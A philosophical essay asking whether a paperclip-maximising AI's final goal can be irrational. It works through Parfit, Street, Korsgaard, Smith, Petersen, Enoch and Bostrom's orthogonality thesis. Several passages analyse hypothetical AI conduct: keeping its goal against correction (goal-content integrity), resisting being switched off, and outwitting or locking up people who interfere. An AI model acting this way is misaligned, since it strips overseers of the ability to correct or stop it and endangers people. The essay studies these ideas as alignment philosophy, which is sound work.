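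Some arbitrary distinctions are harmless. Nobody objects to a collector who keeps only stamps with ships on them. The man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays seems different because the criticism of him starts from a concern he already has. He cares about pain on the other six days, presumably because of what it feels like, and it feels the same on Tuesdays.

An instrumentalist can reply that we have misdescribed this concern. The man wants to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday, and he may care about the day as sincerely as Maurice cared about looking like a coward. The critic must then say that the day gives him no reason to care less about the pain, whatever he thinks. Broome thought even a consistency test would need this kind of judgement, and Parfit chose an example in which it is very easy to make.

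In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit later considered someone who doesn't care about future agony at all. As Edward sets out the argument, its premises are that this person has a reason to avoid future agony, and that subjectivism about reasons entails that they have no such reason. Subjectivism here is the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. If both premises are true, subjectivism is false. This person is equally indifferent to agony on every day, so they draw no arbitrary line. Their fault, if they have one, is failing to care about something that matters.

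Subjectivists can soften their view by counting future desires as well as present ones. Once the agony begins, the person will badly want it to stop, and that later desire might give them a reason now to avoid it. The same reply would give the Tuesday man a reason to choose Wednesday, but only if he will mind the pain when Tuesday comes.

### Street's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" that the man seems irrational only until we describe his psychology in more detail. According to "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), which summarises and replies to Street's paper, she distinguishes two ways of doing this.

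Perhaps the man starts to mind Tuesday's pain once Tuesday begins. Parfit's description suggests this, since the man cares in the normal way, throughout every Tuesday, about what is happening to him. In that case, he arranges on Monday for the pain to fall on Tuesday, then tries on Tuesday to undo the arrangement. An instrumentalist can criticise him for this without saying anything about what is worth wanting. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday he would pay to put it off until Wednesday, and on Wednesday he would pay to postpone it to the following Tuesday, so a clinic could keep charging him twice a week without ever operating.

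Or perhaps his indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls this character Indy, and imagines that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle of indifference to pain. On Tuesdays he still notices pain, but it doesn't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while touching hot coals. He doesn't dread Tuesday's pain beforehand or regret it afterwards. Indy is fully coherent. He seems alien when we imagine him in detail, but it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

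Street's two descriptions put Parfit in a difficult position. If the man minds the pain on Tuesday, his preferences conflict over time, and that inconsistency is enough reason to criticise him. If he doesn't mind it, he may not be suffering, in which case it is reasonable for him to schedule operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* answers with a third character, who feels pain on Tuesdays exactly as he does on other days but discounts it purely because it falls on a Tuesday. In a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. The third man could not, and if he wrongly believed it was Wednesday, the pain would be as agonising as ever.

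The essay then proposes a test in which Indy can choose moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he wants to avoid suffering, as the rest of us do, and was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he chooses the intense suffering, he can no longer defend himself by saying that pain on Tuesdays doesn't trouble him.

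The deception makes this a better example than Parfit's original because it guarantees that the man really suffers and keeps his considered preferences the same throughout. He protests during the ordeal only because he is wrong about the date. So he can be consistent over time and still choose agony, which neither of Street's descriptions allowed.

The example still doesn't prove that he is irrational, and the essay relies on intuition to show that he is. Street could answer that this man is just stranger than Indy, and that we feel sure he is wrong because pain horrifies us on every day of the week. Parfit's side thinks that our horror is a response to something that really is bad. Neither side has a premise that the other must accept, but the intuition is some evidence, because few judgements about what matters are as firm as the judgement that agony is worth avoiding on any day.

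### Mud, radios and blades of grass

Other examples concern people who care about something that seems not worth caring about. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) suggests telling somebody that you want a saucer of mud. They will probably ask what you want it for. If you answer that you just want it, and they take you seriously, they will try to find out what attracts you about it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or is pleasant to touch, or you want something to call your own.

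Anscombe calls an answer that says what is desirable about the thing you want a "desirability-characterisation". Once you have given one, such as that you want mud because it is pleasant to touch, it makes no sense to go on asking "What for?" If you can't give one, the listener can't understand what you mean by saying that you want the mud.

*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's requirement that people see what they want "under the aspect of some good". They can be wrong that the thing has the feature they see in it, but that feature must really be one of the many forms of good. The requirement is fairly weak, because no particular form of good is compulsory. Saying what is good about an aim doesn't put it beyond criticism. Anscombe's example is a Nazi who thinks that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. We can't usefully ask him what that is for, but we can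 still attack his reasoning.

Anscombe's requirement is about whether we can understand someone as wanting a thing, not directly about whether the want is rational. By that requirement, a paperclip maximiser that sees nothing good about paperclips doesn't want them in the sense in which people want things, so it can't want them irrationally in that sense either. It could still have a goal on Dung's account, which requires only that it keep bringing about a certain kind of state.

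Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios is more like the machine, because he is clearly trying to do something. In Quinn's description, which Smithies and Weiss quote in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, the man doesn't turn on the radios to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add that his actions are not reflexes. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives.

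Quinn gave no argument for his view that the man has no reason to turn on radios, so Smithies and Weiss supply one. They propose that people have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy turning on radios and isn't helping anybody, so the only reasonable conclusion is that he has no reason to turn them on.

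In their view, he lacks a feeling of attraction to turning on radios. To desire something is partly to be disposed to feel attracted to it, and our desires give us reasons only because they involve such feelings. Someone who felt drawn to turning on radios would have at least a slight reason to do it, though other considerations might easily outweigh that reason.

If they are right, a machine that makes paperclips without feeling anything has, like the radio man, no desire-based reason for what it does. But a machine that felt attracted to the prospect of more paperclips would have some reason to make them. Most critics of the paperclip maximiser would still object to its goal, because paperclips are no more worthwhile when the machine making them has feelings.

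Feelings complicate the question of whether a goal can be irrational in itself. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in geometrically shaped places such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation. Perhaps the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid it. But if he really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan of life for him will centre on this activity, and it is good for him.

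Rawls thought people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is complex, so someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. The grass counter is an exception. Rawls used him to show that we can define a person's good by a rational plan for that person even if this generalisation fails. People sometimes cite the grass counter as an obvious case of a wasted life, but that is almost the opposite of Rawls's point.

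The man's enjoyment matters a great deal. Pleasure is worth having, so his life contains at least one good even if the number of blades of grass in a square interests no one. The verdict also depends on his being unable to change. If a pill would let him enjoy music and friendship as well, it would be odd for him to refuse it. But the paperclip maximiser needn't enjoy anything. It may also be able to rewrite its goals, and refrain only because that would mean fewer paperclips.

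### An arbitrary distinction and a worthless object

The examples involve two faults that people often confuse. One is making an arbitrary distinction, which means caring about a kind of thing but leaving out some instances for no good reason. The other is pursuing a worthless object, which means aiming at something that has no quality worth wanting for its own sake.

| Agent | Arbitrary distinction | Worthless object |
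|---|---|---|
| The man indifferent to future Tuesdays | Yes | No, since avoiding pain is worthwhile |
| The man who turns on radios | No | Yes |
| The person who wants a saucer of mud | No | Yes, unless they can say what is good about it |
| The man who counts blades of grass | No | The count seems worthless, but his enjoyment isn't |
| The paperclip maximiser | No | Yes, if there is no reason to want paperclips for their own sake |

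The paperclip maximiser has the second fault at most. It treats every paperclip alike, wherever and whenever someone makes it. It also doesn't exclude staples arbitrarily, because it has no general concern for stationery that would include them. A machine that valued paperclips for holding paper together, but ignored any made on a Tuesday, would be much more like Parfit's man.

This limits how well Parfit's best-known argument works against the maximiser. The argument is persuasive partly because the Tuesday man already accepts that pain matters, and we only ask him to apply this to one more day. The maximiser has no existing concern that we could extend in the same way to people or happiness. To show that its goal is irrational, a critic needs something closer to the agony argument, according to which some things are worth caring about even for an agent wholly indifferent to them. Someone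 can think the Tuesday man is irrational and still doubt that claim.

An argument that the maximiser is irrational also has to show more than that its final goal is worthless. If a worthless goal were enough, someone who lined up pebbles for no reason would be irrational too, and most of us wouldn't think so. The stronger objection is that the maximiser would trade anything else for one more paperclip, which gives paperclips far too much weight even if they have some small value.

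### Whether the maximiser is making a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, deny that an AI is making a mistake when it pursues a goal that seems pointless to us. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things*, they describe a machine that wants as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Many people they have met can't help feeling that this machine must be stupid, because anything that really knew what happiness was like would choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing the machine to a very good driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would like to go.

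They think the feeling arises because further reflection and argument could probably persuade a person who spent their life making cubes to do something more meaningful. People want their lives to feel meaningful. The machine doesn't want this, so the same argument wouldn't persuade it. It understands happiness well enough, and correctly judges that happiness is not a cube. It is "correctly computing expected-to-lead-to-titanium-cubes-ness", rather than asking what it should do and getting the answer wrong.

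Much of this is hard to dispute. If the machine never asks what is worth doing, it can't have answered that question wrongly. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that even our deepest sense that happiness is valuable is a fact about how humans see the world, not about arbitrary minds. This doesn't follow from their description of the machine. Defenders of normative reasons can accept that description and still say that there is reason to promote happiness and none to make cubes. Some think an agent that ranks cubes above happiness is wrong in much the same way as one that makes a mathematical error.

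The comparison with mathematics works best for a machine that falsely believes paperclips are valuable, but the maximiser needn't have any belief about their value. A better criticism is that it fails to respond to reasons. That alone doesn't make it irrational, because a stone also fails to respond to reasons and nobody calls a stone irrational. We criticise people for ignoring reasons because we think they can recognise them. It is unclear whether a machine that can explain human ethics perfectly and predict what any philosopher would say about its goal can recognise reasons itself, or only knows a lot about creatures that can.

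### Irrational, immoral and imprudent goals

The objection that the paperclip maximiser would kill everyone is different from the objection that its goal is irrational. A goal can be irrational without being immoral or harming the agent. Suppose the radio man lives alone, has free electricity and turns on one radio a day. He wrongs nobody and loses only a few seconds, but there is still no point in what he does.

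A gangster who wants to rule his neighbourhood by fear has an immoral goal, but we can understand why someone would want power, and nothing in the description suggests that his goal is confused or arbitrary. Parfit wrote that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. Some philosophers think reason requires concern for others, which would make the gangster irrational too, but they need an argument for this beyond the fact that his goal is wicked.

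A goal can also be bad for the agent without being irrational or immoral. Parfit imagined choosing a painful death to save several other people. The choice is clearly worse for him, because if he let them die, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. But he cares more about their survival than his own, and Parfit thought it rational to act on this. The Tuesday man harms himself too, but his preference seems irrational because he gets nothing in return that anyone could think worth the pain.

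We can separate these complaints about the maximiser by imagining it alone in a lifeless galaxy, making paperclips out of dead rock. There it harms nobody else, and probably doesn't harm itself, unless things can go well or badly for it in ways unrelated to paperclips. If it still seems irrational, that must be because making paperclips is pointless. Many people will find their objection much weaker in this case, which suggests that a good part of it was moral.

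### Knowing which goals reasons support

If there are reasons of the kind Parfit believed in, we still need to find out which goals they support. Parfit thought that we can simply see some truths about reasons, as we see that one and one make two. This is plausible for the claim that we have reason to avoid agony, but other cases are much less clear. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wanted there to be parsley on the moon, just because they liked the idea, and who tried to smuggle some into a rocket. Parfit considered this an excellent whim, but thought that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. We may well agree with him, but it is hard to see how we could convince someone who prefers the sea.

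Wanting paperclips seems more like wanting parsley than like wanting agony. To call paperclips worthless, we have to be confident that we haven't overlooked anything good about them, and goodness takes many forms, as Anscombe says. A very large number of identical objects may have some beauty. The judgement that no number of paperclips is worth a city full of people is easier to defend. That is enough to condemn what the maximiser would do, but it doesn't show that wanting paperclips for their own sake is irrational when nothing else is at stake.

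Street has raised a more general doubt in other work. Natural selection shaped what people care about by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce. If truths about reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, selection could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Defenders of such truths usually answer by relying on some of the judgements in question. For example, they say that agony is bad and that selection gave us a horror of it because it tends to go with injury, so in this case selection led us to the truth. This answer is circular in a way, but so is our trust in our senses, which we can check only by using them.

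But a paperclip maximiser with opinions about value could argue in the same way that paperclips are what matters, and that it was lucky its designers happened to make it value them. Its position would be as coherent as ours. Parfit's side can reply that a coherent alternative is not enough reason to give up a belief, just as we needn't doubt the moon landings because someone has invented a coherent conspiracy theory. That reply is a reasonable defence of our confidence that agony matters, but it is much less useful for questions like Stanovich's example of how much income inequality a country should have, where people with coherent values disagree and neither answer is obvious.

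## Whether being an agent requires certain goals

Constitutivists hope to resolve the stalemate between Parfit's side and a paperclip maximiser that disagrees, without appealing to independent facts about value. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivism as a family of attempts to ground normativity in aims or standards that are part of what action and agency are. If these attempts succeed, a machine is subject to those standards just by acting, so it cannot dismiss them as a matter of taste.

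Constitutivists usually compare action to chess. Someone who moves the pieces without aiming at checkmate isn't playing chess, even badly. Constitutivists disagree about which aim is essential to action in this way. For Korsgaard it is making oneself into a unified agent, and for the philosopher David Velleman it is doing what makes sense to oneself. According to Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), constitutivism needs two claims: that the norms of rationality and morality follow from features every agent must have, and that we cannot avoid being agents.

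### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. A hungry dog simply goes for the food, whereas a hungry person can step back from the impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to eat. Her argument, which she first published in 1986 and which Korsgaard (2021) restates in *Valuing Our Humanity*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
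2. Most of the things we pursue are not good in themselves. They matter because they matter to us.
3. So when we treat our ends as good, we credit ourselves with the power to make things worth pursuing by choosing them.
4. In doing this we value our own humanity, which is Kant's word for the capacity to choose ends by reason.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so we must value theirs too.

Critics of the fourth step have objected that a thing can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. Illness, for example, makes medicine valuable but is not good. Korsgaard now replies that valuing a person just means treating what they care about as mattering. Someone who thinks getting their tea matters simply because they want it already values themselves in this sense.

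The fifth step is harder to establish, and Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone isn't enough. I can admit that your goals give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, and still compete with you for the last parking space. She argues instead that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. Korsgaard thinks you can't hear the stranger's question as mere noise, so you have already acknowledged the stranger as someone whose objections count in the way yours do.

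A cruel person might understand the question perfectly and be pleased by it. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) recalls the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a Caligula could be thoroughly coherent and want as much suffering in the world as possible.

Korsgaard's argument runs into trouble earlier with the paperclip maximiser, at the second premise. If the machine has any view about why its ends matter, it can hold that paperclips matter in themselves, not because they matter to it, and that it matters only as a way of making them. It would melt itself down for the last few clips when it ran out of other metal. It would also resist being made to want staples instead, though it would lose nothing by the change if paperclips mattered only because it wanted them. Korsgaard could answer that nothing matters in itself, so the machine is wrong about where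 value comes from. But her argument would then depend on a disputed theory of value, not just on what the machine must accept in order to act.

Even the first premise might not apply to an AI. A machine can accurately model its own goal and predict how that goal will affect its behavior without evaluating whether the goal is a good reason to do anything. By Korsgaard's standards, such a machine would be more like an extraordinarily capable animal than a person.

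### Smith on what an ideal agent wants

The philosopher Michael Smith needs no premise about reflection. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, begins with an idea from Bernard Williams, a follower of Hume on this point: people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if their beliefs and reasoning were beyond criticism. Williams thought that such a person could still want anything at all. Smith thinks this is a contradiction, and argues for it like this:

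1. An agent has two capacities, one for knowing what the world is like and one for realising its desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has both capacities to the full and has them robustly, which means that it would still have and use them if things had gone slightly differently.
3. Agents exist over time, so what an agent can do today depends on what it did earlier. Its earlier self might have deceived it, sabotaged its plans or never bothered to develop its abilities.
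4. If the earlier self refrained only because it happened to feel that way, today's abilities are fragile. An ideal agent must therefore want, for its own sake, to have these capacities and not to interfere with their use.
5. Other agents can deceive, obstruct or neglect it too. So an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents, all of whom want every agent to have the capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
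6. We have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do in our circumstances. So every agent has reason to help others have these capacities and not to interfere with them, as well as reason to do whatever else it wants.

The ban on interference protects infants and many animals as well as adults. Presumably it also protects the maximiser, which has both capacities, as long as the maximiser leaves everyone else alone. The ban lapses when an agent interferes with others, so nobody would wrong the maximiser by stopping it from doing so.

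On Smith's view, the machine in the lifeless galaxy has reason to make paperclips simply because it wants to, since there is nobody to help or hinder. In a populated galaxy, it is open to criticism for lacking two desires that an ideal agent would have, but not for wanting paperclips. This difference fits most people's milder reaction to the lifeless galaxy.

But the verdict depends on the fifth step. The fourth already looks doubtful for the paperclip maximiser, which will take care of its later self anyway because a deceived or broken machine makes fewer paperclips. Almost any other goal would give it the same motive, so it is hardly an accident that it treats itself well.

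The machine needs other agents not to interfere, but it could make sure of that by outwitting them, locking them up or building guards to protect itself. Even if it were safest among agents who cared about everyone, it wouldn't follow that it had to care about them, just as a king is safer when his subjects are loyal, whether or not he is loyal to them.

Smith would reply that the subjects' loyalty is fragile unless they are ideal agents, which they can't be under a king who might turn on them. This is a good answer if goodwill among ideal agents is the only dependable protection. But Smith introduces the required desires as the most straightforward explanation of an agent's robustness, which leaves room for less friendly explanations. For example, a guard that protects the machine because its design allows nothing else seems dependable enough.

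### Petersen on working out what a goal means

Petersen's argument is about machines from the start, and uses the example of one instructed to maximise paperclips. That instruction is much vaguer than it looks. It leaves open whether staples or C-clamps count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, so flimsy that it would snap at once, or present only in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether a paperclip counts if nobody will ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with a goal of any complexity has to learn what its final goal is.

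A machine that revises its final goal seems to face what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If it checked the goal against some further goal, the further goal would turn out to be the final one, and if it checked the goal against nothing, the change would be arbitrary. Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth over money. Petersen proposes that they do this by seeking coherence, adjusting their goals and beliefs until they support one another. Coherence is substantive enough to guide this process but too formal to be a goal itself.

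From there the argument moves outward:

1. An agent that plans coherently has to cooperate with its future selves. Otherwise it is like the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, who would need to hire thugs to drag him to his Tuesday operation.
2. Software can copy itself, split and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendant. What connects them is a shared goal, which Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".
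3. The thread also runs backwards. The machine aims its successors at its own goals, and its designers aimed it at theirs, so their goals help to determine what its own goal is. It can work out why people want paperclips, and will therefore make useful ones.
4. The designers' goals are connected in the same way with those of other people. The machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and that is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

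The argument depends most on its third step, which Petersen describes as an addition to ideas Bostrom already accepts. Knowing what somebody made you for doesn't normally make their aim yours. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and go to sea anyway. Petersen could reply that the daughter already has aims of her own, whereas the machine is still finding out what its aim is. The machine is more like an executor who has to consider what a dead woman wanted because her will is too badly drafted to settle it.

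That reply is convincing where the instruction leaves gaps. If the machine has no view about whether unusable paperclips count, its designers' purpose is an obvious guide, and a machine that made only useful paperclips would be far less dangerous. But it will follow that guide only if it treats the word "paperclip" as standing for something its designers had in mind. It could instead choose whichever definition was easiest to satisfy, and its goals and beliefs would be just as coherent. The fourth step requires even more, since the executor of one person's will has no duty to reconcile it with everybody else's.

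Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also allows a possible exception, in which somebody specifies a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and leaves the machine nothing to learn about its goal. If that were enough to produce a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

### Enoch's shmagents

Suppose one of these arguments shows that nothing counts as an agent unless it respects other agents. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch imagines someone who accepts this conclusion but is unmoved by it: "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." This person is happy to be a shmagent, which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have.

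Enoch argues that the standards of agency would bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason has to come from something other than those standards. He compares agency to chess. The rules and aim of the game can make moving the rook the correct move, but a player has a reason to move it only if they have a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, the player has no reason to move the rook and a strong reason to leave.

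Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess. A chess player can stop playing while considering whether to continue, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is still weighing reasons, and so is still exercising agency. Nor can anyone merely pretend to be an agent. A prisoner forced at gunpoint to move chess pieces may only be pretending to play, but pretending is itself something that agents do.

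Ferrero grants that there could be beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. He argues that they pose no philosophical challenge because they aren't taking part in any argument. If one of them produced the sounds of Enoch's speech, he thinks, it would be like a parrot trained to recite it.

This is a fair answer to a sceptic who asks for a reason to be an agent, but it is less useful against the maximiser, which has not asked for one and can go on building factories without it. Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) makes the related complaint that the standard reply covers agents who consider giving up agency but not shmagents who are already outside it.

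Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, gives up the claim that agency is inescapable, since people escape it every night by falling asleep. It's true that they can leave it on purpose only by doing something, but then you can leave your office only by doing something in your office, and nobody thinks offices are inescapable. He separates two questions instead:

- An agent can ask whether to remain one, for instance before taking a pill to become unconscious and so immune to torture. This makes sense, and the standards of agency themselves supply the answer. They may recommend taking the pill.
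- A non-agent can't have a reason to become an agent, because only something that can act for reasons has reasons to act. Squirrels do all sorts of things, but on this view there is no point in asking what reasons they have.

If Silverstein is right, agency needs no further reason behind it, because being a reason for an action consists in being suitably related to the aim that all agents share. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* agrees that the nature of agency can ground reasons for agents to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Silverstein notes that Enoch himself, in the later paper, allows that such an explanation might be available.

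This defends constitutivism fairly well, but it greatly weakens the critic's case against the maximiser. If the machine is not an agent, it has no reasons and so cannot be irrational. Dung makes a parallel point about moral judgement in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges killing to be wrong is motivated not to kill. On their view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

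Ferrero and Silverstein also doubt that a shmagent could be much like an agent, and this reply matters more for machines. If the feature a shmagent lacks is essential to agency, removing it should change nearly everything. Silverstein compares the idea of a shmagent to that of a game just like chess but without the pieces, the board or the rules. He thinks a shmagent would at best resemble what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them move it.

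Whether this is plausible depends on the feature. A machine that couldn't connect means with ends would be helpless, but it is much less clear why a machine that didn't value other agents would be worse at metallurgy. A wanton with one stable desire and excellent foresight could also be very effective, and the paperclip maximiser is roughly such an agent. Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities, not just to count as an agent.

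### Thin standards and rich ones

Constitutivists therefore face a dilemma about artificial systems. They can describe agency minimally, so that its standards apply to anything that pursues goals effectively, or they can build in enough requirements that its standards rule out goals like the maximiser's.

| Proposed standard | Does the paperclip maximiser meet it? |
|---|---|
| Connect means with ends | Yes |
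| Preserve one's own ability to know and act | Yes, because this leads to more paperclips |
| Do what makes sense to oneself, as Velleman proposes | Yes, since its conduct is easy to explain by its goal |
| Act only on principles one could will as laws | Yes, since it would be delighted if everyone made paperclips |
| Value rational nature in others, as Korsgaard proposes | No |
| Want every agent to have the capacities of agency, as Smith proposes | No |

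The first four standards exclude very little. They would count against a system whose only final goal was to fail at whatever it tried, or one that destroyed its own memory for no reason, but neither would be effective anyway. Korsgaard concedes that the fourth, which requires an agent to act on some law, doesn't settle which law, and that by itself it would allow an agent to live by the law of doing whatever it desires at the moment.

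The last two standards do exclude the maximiser's way of life. But if something must meet them to be an agent, the machine isn't one. It still wins contracts and builds factories, and people still have to deal with it.

Smith has the best chance of avoiding this choice, because he requires much less of an agent than of an ideal agent. He counts anything that can know its world and realise its desires as an agent. The maximiser therefore qualifies, but it can still fall short of what an ideal agent would want. Smith can thus hold that it is open to rational criticism, however effective it is, without denying that it acts. A machine's indifference to the ideal is not by itself an objection, since a standard can apply to an agent it doesn't motivate. But Smith still has to show that caring about other agents is part of the ideal of agency, and not just one of several ways for an agent to be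 secure.

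## Whether greater intelligence would correct a bad goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on effective machines to acquire rational goals as they become more intelligent. Many people expect that they would, because a clever enough machine would notice that making paperclips is pointless and find something better to do.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary independently of the other. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, more or less every point represents an agent that could exist in principle. For example, a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A system with very little memory might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted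 to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his orthogonality thesis is not about rationality in any richer sense. He allows that Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays may be irrational. This would count against the thesis only if the man also had to be unintelligent, and he does not. Someone who considers the paperclip maximiser substantively irrational can therefore accept the thesis. In fact, anyone who says that a system can be highly intelligent without having rational goals needs something like the thesis, because otherwise enough intelligence would bring rational goals with it.

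The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but it doesn't depend on that view. Bostrom describes three ways a superintelligence could have almost any goal even if some beliefs about what is good do motivate whoever holds them. It might have other desires strong enough to override these beliefs. It might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. These possibilities are enough to support the thesis, because the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal can still be hard to build.

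### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse people who worry about human extinction from AI of using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence.

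The first premise is plausible if it refers to more of the general intelligence that people have. But people can reflect on their goals and revise them. The second premise is plausible if it refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal. Both premises may be true on these readings, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises concern different abilities.

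Müller and Cannon consider a chess program. An ordinary one deals only with the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it could win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this broadly wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters. They also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they don't seem to expect it to conclude that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

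Müller and Cannon list four things that might keep a superintelligence from correcting its goal, and answer that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The mathematician Olle Häggström went through the list in a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021).

| Possible obstacle | Häggström's answer |
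|---|---|
| It would be unable to reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can |
| It would be able to reflect but wouldn't do so | It would reflect sometimes, but nobody knows how often |
| It would reflect but never revise its goals | Nearly right, because it would revise them only in special situations, mostly involving other agents |
| It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones | No, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

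Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the improved AlphaGo will correctly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when neither affects the game.

This is an odd reading of "better", since a superintelligence would know that people don't use the word that way. Dung answers more simply that understanding what is right differs from being moved by it. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but not necessarily of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still not want to do it.

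With this distinction, both premises can refer to general intelligence, so the argument is no longer invalid for the reason Müller and Cannon give. They anticipate this response and say it needs defending, because it isn't obvious that an agent could have moral insight without any moral motivation. The usual defence is that a capable agent has a strong reason not to change its final goal.

### Scoring a change of goal

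Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers replacing its goal with human flourishing. If it keeps its present goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it switches, it expects to make only 1,000, because people don't need many. Let us also score flourishing from 0 to 100.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Adopt the flourishing goal | 1,000 | 100 |

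The machine hasn't switched yet, so it goes by the paperclip column and keeps its goal, even though switching looks much better by the right-hand column. More intelligence would make its estimates more accurate and help it see that switching would mean 999,000 fewer paperclips, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to use the right-hand column.

The general argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its present final goal best.
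2. Changing that goal is one of the actions it can consider.
3. An agent that gives up a goal will usually do less to achieve it.
4. So the agent will usually choose to keep its final goal.

Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. A software agent could accept being deleted if a copy with the same goal carried on.

The argument doesn't show that the goal is good. It applies equally to a machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to spread it. It also assumes an agent that settles every question, including what to value, by consulting one fixed goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier aim. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a pure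 paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

Häggström later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. If we can always redescribe a change of goal as serving some deeper goal, no final goal ever changes, whatever the agent does. The claim that final goals are stable would then predict as little as the utility function that gives the highest rank to whatever a stone does.

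People certainly seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives they don't revise, such as those for food and oxygen. This is hard to believe, since hunger strikers override one of those drives and few people would say that they live in order to breathe. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that people and machines are very different, and that the goals of many current AI systems seem to come from a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of people.

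### When an agent would change its own goal

Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its final goal, and mentions four kinds of case:

- **Signalling.** If other agents can inspect its goals, they may make deals with it only if it values keeping its word.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may want it to have certain goals, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
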